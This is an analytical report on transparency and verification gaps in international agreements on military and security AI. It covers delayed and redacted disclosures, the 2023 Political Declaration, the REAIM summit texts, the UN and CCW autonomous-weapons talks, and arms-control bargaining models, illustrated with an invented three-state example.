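# Transparency in international agreements on military and security AI: delayed disclosure, withheld data and verification before full launch

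## What counts as a transparency gap

A transparency gap is the difference, at a given time, between what one participant knows about an artificial intelligence (AI) system and what it has told the others. Armed forces and security agencies are adopting AI for work that ranges from choosing targets to defending computer networks. Pearson observes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the technology has moved from experiment to operational use. Often a government or company builds a system, tests it on a small scale, gives a few chosen users access, and only later opens it to all its intended users. During these stages, some participants know more than others about what the system does, how it performed in tests and where it failed.

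Such gaps matter most where states have promised one another some openness, or where they rely on the same system.

### The systems concerned

Decision-support software sifts sensor data and intelligence to propose actions, including what to strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes contractors' products that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Autonomous weapons go further by selecting and attacking targets without a person approving each strike. Diplomats long focused only on these weapons, which are a narrow part of the field according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. In late 2024 the UN General Assembly called for military AI to be examined beyond weapon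 systems.

Network-defence systems watch the traffic on military computer networks and raise an alarm, or cut a connection, when they detect an intrusion. Frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, belong here too when they have strong hacking ability, because the same model that helps an office worker write code may help an attacker break into a network. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a possible treaty rule that would require developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level.

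In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy or license military AI rather than build it, and warns that they may not fully understand what they are buying, what others are deploying or what has failed.

### Declarations, notifications and checks

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control. A declaration is a state's formal statement, made under an agreement, about what it holds or does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, describes a typical example in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Within 30 days of the end of the month in which a standard safeguards agreement enters into force, the state must send the agency an initial report on all the nuclear material the agreement covers.

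A notification is a message about a particular event or change, due by a set time before or after it. For example, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily notify the IAEA at least ten days before exporting more than a threshold quantity of nuclear material for peaceful purposes to a state without nuclear weapons.

The deadline for disclosure can matter as much as the duty to disclose. States once had to send the IAEA preliminary design information on a new nuclear facility 180 days before nuclear material entered it, by which time they could have built most of the plant. In 1992, the agency's board approved a rule that requires states to send this information as soon as they decide to build.

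Verification means checking a declaration or promise against evidence that the party making it does not fully control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification need not provide certainty. The IAEA, for example, aims for credible assurance and does not claim to provide absolute assurance.

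A state's declaration is incorrect if it lists ten kilograms of plutonium at a plant that holds twelve. It is incomplete if it describes that plant accurately but omits a second one. Inspectors can test correctness by taking measurements at the declared plant. Completeness is harder to test because they don't know where an undeclared plant would be, and Baker found that an older IAEA system designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI. A verifier has to establish that declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim, and that no undeclared uses exist in either known or hidden data centres.

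Managed access is a compromise for inspections at sensitive sites. The host may shield agreed secrets but must still help inspectors answer their question. In the IAEA's version, a state can ask for arrangements that protect, for example, commercially sensitive information or information that would help someone build a weapon. Those arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the site holds no undeclared material or activities.

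Terms for the stages of adoption are less settled. A phased rollout puts a system into use in stages, with more users or functions at each. Early access means that selected parties use or test the system before full launch. Full launch is when all intended users have the system with its intended functions.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, three allied states, A, B and C, agree to share an AI system that detects attacks on military networks. The dates and figures in the example are also invented.

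State A develops the system and in January starts a pilot on its own networks. By the end of March its testers have written a report showing that the system catches most intrusions but often misses attackers who log in with stolen passwords. In April B and C get early access. They see alarms for some of their own networks, but they cannot run tests or inspect the settings. The test report reaches them in September, with the pages on stolen passwords blacked out. In October the system fully launches in all three states. B's laboratory cannot start testing it until December.

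One of the three separate gaps here is delay. From April to September, B and C use the system without the report that A's testers finished in March. The report's eventual arrival does not undo what happened in the meantime. B may already have switched off an older detector that was good at spotting stolen passwords. A deadline for sharing test reports would have dealt with the delay.

B will not learn what is on the blacked-out pages by waiting. A may have a good reason to redact them, since a list of the attacks that a defence misses would also help attackers (the transparency-security trade-off). But B cannot tell whether A is protecting a secret or hiding something embarrassing. B does at least know that something is missing, which it would not if A had quietly removed the pages. The natural remedy is managed access, in which B's experts might read the pages in a secure room in A, or submit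 simulated attacks and receive only the result.

The October launch would remain a problem even if A had sent the whole report in March. B and C would know what A's testers wrote, but they would still have only A's word that the tests were sound. Even if A is hiding nothing, its testers may have made a mistake that nobody else has been in a position to catch. A condition on the launch itself would help. Baker and colleagues mention such a rule for frontier models, under which wide deployment may proceed only after an evaluation has found the risks to international security manageable.

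### Why AI is harder to declare than a missile

Arms control inspectors have mostly dealt with objects. Fujimoto and Benz recall two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron signatures. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Baker likewise finds no obvious nuclear precedent for verifying software.

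Objects can also be counted, and a count makes sampling possible. Say a store holds N containers, and a cheat would have to tamper with at least D of them to divert a significant amount. The IAEA calculates how many containers to check as

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where β is the probability of missing the tampering that the agency is prepared to accept. With 100 containers, 10 of them falsified, and β set at 0.1, inspectors need to check 21, assuming that their instruments are accurate. The calculation depends on knowing N. A trained AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy without disturbing the original, so there is no fixed N to start from. An inspector who watches someone delete one copy learns little about whether others exist.

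The chips that run large models are a partial exception. They are physical, and Baker points out that their supply chain is highly concentrated, which makes it more plausible that inspectors could account for them as they do for uranium. But the methods that Baker and colleagues examine cover projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and they concede that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military applications. Accounting for chips would therefore reveal the training of a frontier model but might well miss A's network detector. Testing products on public sale is not enough either, because it would miss non-public deployments, and a dishonest operator might recognise the test and fake the answers.

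Software also changes after testing. If A sends out an update in July, its March report was accurate when A made it but now describes a version no longer in use. Argüello therefore wants states to keep an inventory of versions and updates, and to find out before they buy whether the supplier can alter the system remotely. An agreement would still have to settle how large a change must be to require notification. If every patch counts, partners will be overwhelmed with notifications, and if only new products count, a system could change a great deal without being reported.

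Performance also depends on data and setting. Suppose A's testers find that the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless connections on A's networks. B's networks run older software, and their ordinary traffic differs from the A traffic the detector was trained on, so the rate there is 1 in 1,000. If each state has five million harmless connections a day, A's staff face 500 false alarms and B's face 5,000, which may be more than anyone can read. A's report was a poor guide for B, even though it was true and left out nothing that A knew.

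A government may be unable to declare some information because its suppliers have not shared it. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that private companies are driving AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and that the technology may advance while diplomats are still negotiating.

### Rivals, allies and the public

Between rivals, disclosure serves mainly to reduce suspicion, and each side has to consider that the other may be deceiving it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) discusses the obvious example, the United States and China, after a year in which AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's September visit to the White House. Rivals who cannot agree on limits may still adopt confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps to reduce suspicion or the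 risk of misunderstanding. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control proper and see these measures as the tool available in the meantime.

Some rival states do not take part in the same talks. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the hosts of the REAIM summits, a Dutch-initiated series on responsible military AI, did not invite Russia, and the United States stayed away from the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. States have so far accepted no strong duty to disclose military AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons ended with a plan for further talks and no firm commitment.

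Allies worry less than rivals about deception but need far more detail. A rival may be content to learn that a system exists and stays within agreed bounds, but an ally that connects its networks to that system has to know how often it fails. The Pentagon's programme for linking sensors and commanders across its forces, which relies on AI to interpret incoming data, now has a combined version that includes allies and partners. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, describe the difficulties of such cooperation from an Australian point of view, with AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, in mind. The partners have different legal requirements and assurance standards, and they must work out who is responsible for what. A test report that satisfies the developer's regulator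 may not answer a partner's questions.

Disclosure to partners also differs from disclosure to the public. States give the IAEA detailed declarations, but the public mainly sees the agency's conclusions. Under a separate set of guidelines, some states publish annual statements of their civil plutonium holdings. In the invented case, A could close every gap with B and C while the public in all three states remained unaware that the system existed.

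### What different evidence can answer

Several kinds of evidence bear on these gaps, and each suits a different question.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of agreements | What must states disclose, to whom and by when? | Whether they comply |
| Formal models | When does a state gain by withholding information? | Whether real governments reason that way |
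| Reporting records | How many returns are late, missing or confidential? | Why, and whether the returns on file are true |
| Arms control cases | How have deadlines and inspections worked for weapons and nuclear material? | Whether the same methods suit software |
| Shared military programmes | What do partners learn about a system they have joined? | Exchanges that remain classified |
| The 2026 disputes over early access to AI models | Which governments saw a model before its release? | How much they learned from it |
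| Technical trials | Can a checker confirm a claim without seeing the secret behind it? | Whether states would accept the method |

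## What the agreements on military AI require states to disclose

None of the multilateral texts on military AI obliges a state to tell another state how a particular system performed in tests, or that it failed. Since 2023 governments have agreed on extensive language about testing, record-keeping and legal review. The documents states produce as a result would help a partner judge whether a system works, but each state keeps its own. Governments have encouraged one another to share mostly descriptions of their policies and procedures, when each sees fit.

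### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and unveiled it in The Hague in February 2023. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration has no legal force. It lists ten measures that states "should" take, followed by six commitments that endorsing states "will" carry out, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023).

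Only one of the declaration's six undertakings directly concerns disclosure. Under it, endorsing states will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". A government could fulfil this undertaking by publishing its testing policy without disclosing any individual test. The declaration sets no date or format for the release and names no body to receive the information. It has no security exception, but one is hardly necessary because each state judges for itself what is appropriate.

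Under paragraph F of the declaration, states should make the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind their military AI "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that states need not let anyone outside their own defence establishments conduct audits. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the declaration. This interpretation does not bind other endorsing states, but the word "their" in paragraph F supports it.

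In the hypothetical alliance of A, B and C, A satisfies paragraph F because its own ministry can read the March report on stolen passwords, even though B and C see nothing. Better auditing inside A could widen the transparency gap, since A would learn more about its detector without telling B any more than before.

The remaining measures are similar. Under paragraph I, states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and monitor systems that keep learning or updating, to make sure critical safety features do not degrade. Under paragraph C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences. Steene and Jenks cite the example of a Pentagon directive that requires senior-level review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. This review is a real check before launch, but the state conducts it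 on weapons it wants to launch.

The declaration's strength is its breadth. Steene and Jenks stress that "military AI capabilities" include weapons, decision-support software and even payroll systems, so A's network detector would fall under it. Endorsing states also promised to continue their discussions. At their first plenary, in March 2024, they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A government could volunteer a test result in one of these groups, but it has not promised to do so.

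### Three summits on responsible military AI

States have endorsed one document at each REAIM summit: the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. None is legally binding.

Paragraph 8 of the REAIM Call to Action (2023) describes the difficulty behind phased rollouts. A state that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind militarily, and one that adopts it without enough research and testing may cause accidental harm. In response, participants only saw a need to exchange more lessons on reducing risk. Paragraph 14 also promotes the exchange of good practices and lessons among states, to help them understand one another's "national frameworks and policies".

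The only security exception in the 2023 text applies to companies. Paragraph 23 encourages them to share good practices on responsible AI, "bearing in mind national security considerations and restrictions on commercial proprietary information". Governments attached no such exception to their own exchanges, presumably because their commitments were too limited to require one.

The Blueprint from REAIM (2024) is more specific about systems. Paragraph 4 says that combat decision-support and cyber operations, among other uses, deserve particular attention. In paragraph 10, participants commit only to "engaging in further discussions" about measures such as rigorous test protocols, not to testing itself. Paragraph 11 encourages states to build confidence and exchange information on good practices. It also invites industry, academia and others to take part, for instance by circulating case studies.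 Partners would learn more from a candid case study of a failed system than from any policy paper, but nobody has to write one. Paragraph 17 mentions data exchange only as a subject for further discussion.

In A Coruña, REAIM participants agreed on something closer to a working manual. Its section on action at national level covers much of what an evaluator would look for:

- States should consider risk assessments before deploying a system, and update them as the system and its surroundings change (paragraph 14).
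- They should promote robust testing and tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it (paragraph 15).
- They should keep audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, with mechanisms for reporting incidents (paragraph 18).

The advice in paragraph 15 is relevant to the invented case, where a detector tested on A's traffic raised ten times as many false alarms on B's. If A had recorded that it had validated the detector only on its own networks, and B had seen that record, B would have had reason to run its own tests before relying on the detector.

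A separate section, on action at international level, covers disclosure to other states. Under paragraph 23(a), states may share their policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal review and risk assessment. The clause covers risk assessment methods but not the assessments themselves, so a state could share its testing handbook, withhold everything its testers found, and still do what the paragraph suggests. Paragraph 23 also covers seminars, table-top exercises, possible visits to facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

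### "Where consistent with national security"

Under paragraph 23(a), states are to share the information "where consistent with national security", and a similar phrase governs visits under paragraph 23(c). The measures are also "voluntary", states undertake them "as appropriate", and the information is to be "appropriate".

A government that relies on the exception decides alone whether it applies. It does not have to tell the others that it has withheld anything, and no one can ask for the decision to be reviewed. This gives it much more freedom than managed access, which still obliges a state to help inspectors answer their question. In the invented example, B could see that A had blacked out some pages. Under paragraph 23(a), A could withhold the whole report, and B would have no sign that it existed.

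Some exception is reasonable, since A should not circulate its list of missed attacks widely. But A can protect the list without hiding that it exists. A could say that it has a test report, that it has withheld four pages, and that those pages describe weaknesses it has not yet repaired. No text on military AI calls for even this limited disclosure, which would tell B enough to keep its older detector running.

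The exception changes little in practice in a voluntary text, because states can already decline to share for any reason. It would matter far more in a treaty. If negotiators copied the phrase unchanged into a binding duty to report, each state alone would still decide when the duty applied. The draft rules on autonomous weapons already contain very similar wording.

### Who has endorsed the summit texts

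Fifty-seven states supported the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. South Korea's Foreign Ministry counted 61 states supporting the Blueprint, which the United States endorsed and China did not.

Only 35 of the 85 states attending the A Coruña summit endorsed the declaration there, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, puts the number at 40 by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a later list from the host country's Foreign Ministry, Spain's, names 45 states.

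Three of those 45 states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, have nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom and Australia support this voluntary text, but the United States, their close military partner in AUKUS, is not on the list.

States may have backed away because the document had become more concrete. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several attendees and delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, and RSIS adds the summit's long postponement and poor relations between Washington and Beijing. The endorsement totals don't show how much each factor mattered. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, saw a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not.

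RSIS also notes that the Pathways omit three of the five core recommendations made by an expert commission attached to the summits. One of the three was for a permanent dialogue mechanism, and RSIS attributes its absence to wariness about the cost of new international bodies. Without a standing body, states have nowhere to send reports and nobody is there to notice when one is missing.

### The General Assembly

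The Netherlands and South Korea took some of the summits' ideas to the UN General Assembly by sponsoring two resolutions on military AI in general. Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, asked the secretary-general to gather governments' views, and his 2025 report included the views they chose to submit.

Resolution 80/58 followed in December 2025. Under the main practical provisions quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states would hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, also open to companies, academics and civil society. UNODA would then give the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, "a written factual summary" of the exchanges. The resolution did not require governments to report on their systems.

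Even so, the resolution met opposition in the First Committee, which approved the draft by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States, which had voted for the 2024 version, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against it. Its delegation said the text risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Three days of talks fall far short of such control, so the delegation was objecting to where they might lead. The objection suggests that making an exchange voluntary is not enough to win every government's consent.

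The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts described uses of AI such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran. The United States did not take part, so no American official was there to correct or add to the account. Possible responses ranged from a voluntary pledge and information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do in the autumn.

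That autumn's vote on military AI was specifically about autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour. The group had recorded 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions on the previous resolution in the First Committee a year earlier.

In November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee approved a separate Russian proposal on governing AI by 79 votes to 57. The text leaves out military use, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

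### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only area of military AI in which states have come close to negotiating rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. From 2024 to 2026, its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

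The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, narrowly defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a long argument over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition, while New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought that including identification could narrow the group's work too far. The choice also determines which systems any future reporting rule would cover. Targeting software that waits for an officer to approve each strike would fall outside the definition, as would A's network detector.

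Section IV of the draft lists steps that states should take before a possible deployment and, where applicable, throughout a weapon's life, including reviewing whether its use would be lawful. For these reviews, "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States is encouraged", with due regard for national security and commercial secrets. As in the 2026 summit text, this exchange covers how states conduct reviews but not what they conclude about a given weapon.

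Under section IV of the draft, states should review any modification, including a software update, that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This threshold is sensible because it excludes trivial patches and covers changes that matter to the people the weapon could harm. A future agreement could use the same test to decide which updates a state must report to others, but in the draft it leads only to another internal review.

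Under the firmer wording of Section V, states "must" have effective mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. But the draft describes these mechanisms as "internal", so a state could comply fully without telling any other government about an incident.

The group adopted its final elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week. In an automatic transcript of his speech, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists a characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He does not mention exchanges between states.

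Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that "important paragraphs" were gone, but did not say which. UNODA's document list is consistent with a late rewrite, since it dates the revised draft report 3 September, one day before adoption. The December clause on voluntary exchange is therefore evidence of what negotiators had considered, but neither speech shows whether it survived.

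At the Review Conference in November, governments had to decide what to do with this work. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW parties. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

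Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers ruled out a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

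### Civil AI law and newer channels

Some rules for civil AI set deadlines for reporting. Under the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to report, within two years of joining, how it is carrying out the treaty.

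The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A product that a company sells to banks as well as to an army does not serve those purposes exclusively, so its civil use remains under the Act, and a partner government might learn something about the product through the Act. The Council of Europe's convention excludes matters of national defence entirely, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests.

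Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. These alerts are closer to arms control notifications than anything in the REAIM documents. But the Paris Call sets no deadline for them, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

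After the September 2026 summit between the United States and China, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel lets an official quickly warn the other side that a system has misbehaved. It cannot force the official to do so, and it helps little if the two sides define an incident differently.

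### The clauses side by side

The table lists each text's disclosure terms. Only the two civil instruments in the last row are legally binding on states.

| Text | Who tells whom | What | By when | Exception | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Endorsing states tell the public | "Appropriate" information on implementation | No date | Each state decides what is appropriate | The state's own defence staff |
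| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | States tell one another; companies tell others | Good practices and lessons | No date | For companies: national security and commercial secrets | Nobody |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | States tell one another | Good practices and lessons | No date | None stated | Nobody |
| REAIM Pathways (2026) | States tell one another | Policies, oversight arrangements, review and risk-assessment methods | No date | "Where consistent with national security" | Nobody outside the state |
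| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Willing states tell the UN and one another | Views on military AI | For the 2025 report and the June 2026 meeting | None needed | Nobody |
| Autonomous weapons draft (December 2025) | States tell one another | Practices in legal review | No date | National security and commercial secrets | The state itself |
| Autonomous weapons elements (September 2026) | No exchange in the chair's summary | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
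| Paris Call (2026) | Signatories alert one another | Serious incidents | No deadline | Testing only "where appropriate" | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act and Council of Europe convention | Suppliers tell authorities; parties tell one another | Civil incidents; steps to carry out the treaty | 15 days; two years | Military and defence uses | Regulators; the parties |

For military systems, none of these texts sets a deadline for disclosure or requires states to explain a redaction. The wording of the September 2026 elements could differ, though nothing in the chair's description suggests that it does.

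The agreements say that a state should complete risk assessments, tests and legal reviews before it deploys a system. The state conducts all of these checks itself, and no partner or outside body has to agree with the result. In the invented case, A could have launched its detector in October, two months before B's laboratory could begin its own tests, and still complied with all of these agreements. Arms control treaties on older weapons are much stricter about dates, and some require notice before a new weapon enters service.

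### Voluntary exchange or binding reports

Supporters of voluntary exchange can argue that it is more achievable than a binding duty to report. The United States prefers non-binding norms, and Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. As long as the CCW works by consensus, either state can block a reporting duty there, and a treaty without them would produce no reports on their systems. Voluntary exchange can also begin at once and cover all military AI, whereas the CCW talks concern only autonomous weapons.

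Officers may also be more candid about a failed trial in a closed workshop than in a formal report that another government could later cite as proof of a breach. This is plausible, particularly among allies, but none of the documents offers evidence on it.

The record since 2023 weakens the first of these arguments, that voluntary terms would bring in the large military powers. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, but by 2026 neither would endorse the Pathways, which was just as voluntary. The United States had also voted against the resolution that arranged the June talks, and then did not attend the talks.

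Voluntary exchange also makes silence hard to interpret. If B shares nothing about its drones, it may have no drones, lack the staff to write reports, or have something to hide. Under a binding duty, B would have to submit a report even if it had no drones. Its partners could ask about a missing report without seeming to accuse B of more than being late.

Supporters of binding rules have made specific complaints about the autonomous weapons draft. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports on a January meeting between the chair and observers, including states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners. A few objected that the draft only recommends legal reviews, testing and training when it should require them. Others worried about continual updates, and wanted the text to specify that changes to an AI system must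 lead to new training and technical support.

The participants' sharpest criticism was of a clause in the draft that would let states keep a minimum number of otherwise unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair explained that the clause came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans cluster munitions but allows a similar exception. One participant pointed out that the drafters had copied the exception without the reporting and transparency duties that accompany it. The convention requires a state that keeps cluster munitions to account for them to the other parties, but the draft would not require this for autonomous weapons.

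States have already accepted such reporting for cluster munitions, which is a strong answer to the claim that it is unrealistic for weapons. This precedent is less conclusive for software, because a state can count the cluster munitions it has kept far more easily than the copies of a program.

Bruun and colleagues note that a majority of states frustrated with the consensus rule might move the work to the General Assembly, or outside the UN entirely, as states did with the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Members of such a treaty could require one another to report. The United States and Russia would probably not join, at least at first, so the treaty would narrow the information gap among its members but not between rivals.

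Making disclosure legally binding would not be enough. A binding duty to share "relevant practices", with each state judging what its security allows, would produce handbooks on legal review and very few test results. A voluntary text could achieve more if it specified what a useful report contains, set a deadline, and called for states to mark what they had left out. When the expert group starts drafting in 2027, it could begin with such a reporting clause, worded to suit either a protocol or a framework, and choose between the two later.

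## Models of why states withhold information

A government can refuse the transparency an agreement needs to work, even when it would gain from the agreement. Political scientists have modelled how rivals make this choice about their weapons, so their results apply better to the United States and China than to three allies that share a network detector. Economists have studied a similar choice by sellers who know more about their products than their customers do.

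### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the scarcity of arms control to a transparency-security trade-off. An agreement needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that access endangers the inspected state. States seldom allow inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side look.

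One model has a host state, which could arm in secret, and an inspecting state that wants to prevent it. The two bargain in repeated rounds over something they both want. In each round, the host can spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. Success makes the host stronger, and both states see it. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the inspecting state detects it with probability τ. The host can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but this may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

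The host will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value a deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the inspecting state can use it to reward the host. The expression in brackets is the probability of detecting cheating. G is how much better off the host would be with new weapons than under punishment, and δ is a number below 1 that makes later rounds count for less. More access raises τ, which raises the left side, so the condition sets a minimum level of access.

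Access also has a maximum level, because more access gives the inspecting state more to gain from turning on the host. Coe and Vaynman add what the inspecting state could get that way to what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the sum exceeds the total that the deal can divide between them, no division will satisfy both. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum level of access is no higher than the maximum.

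In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would see a violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both sides would save money. The obstacle to agreement is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use whatever else it learns.

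Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. They accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder, because a host might be punished even when it complied. The model also leaves out the cost of inspections, which they consider tiny compared with that of an arms race. In the main version only one side can arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

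### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A host gains 10 if it cheats and nobody notices, loses 20 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

This falls to zero when p reaches one third. Inspectors can miss most violations and still deter them.

Suppose that giving inspectors a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating exposes secrets worth 8 to the host, while the agreement saves it 6 in military spending. The host would lose 2 by signing, so it refuses. If a better inspection method gives the same chance of detection but exposes secrets worth only 4, the host gains 2 and signs. The host's honesty does not explain the difference, because it would not have gained by cheating in either case.

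The inspecting state could offer the host 3 as compensation for the more intrusive version. Coe and Vaynman's model allows such offers, but they fail when the trade-off is severe, because the inspecting state may learn the host's secrets and then stop compensating it.

The example also suggests why a state might delay disclosure instead of refusing it. In the invented alliance, A's list of missed attacks is most dangerous before A fixes the weakness in its detector. After the repair, the exposure cost might drop from 8 to 4, and A could safely release the list in September after withholding it in April.

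### Iraq, Britain and the missile treaty

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared for his own safety. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his bodyguards. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at palaces and security sites. Senior American officials, largely unaware of Saddam's fear, took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

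A state can have reason to hide a weakness from its friends as well as its enemies. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". It was particularly worried that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, might stop believing in the guarantee.

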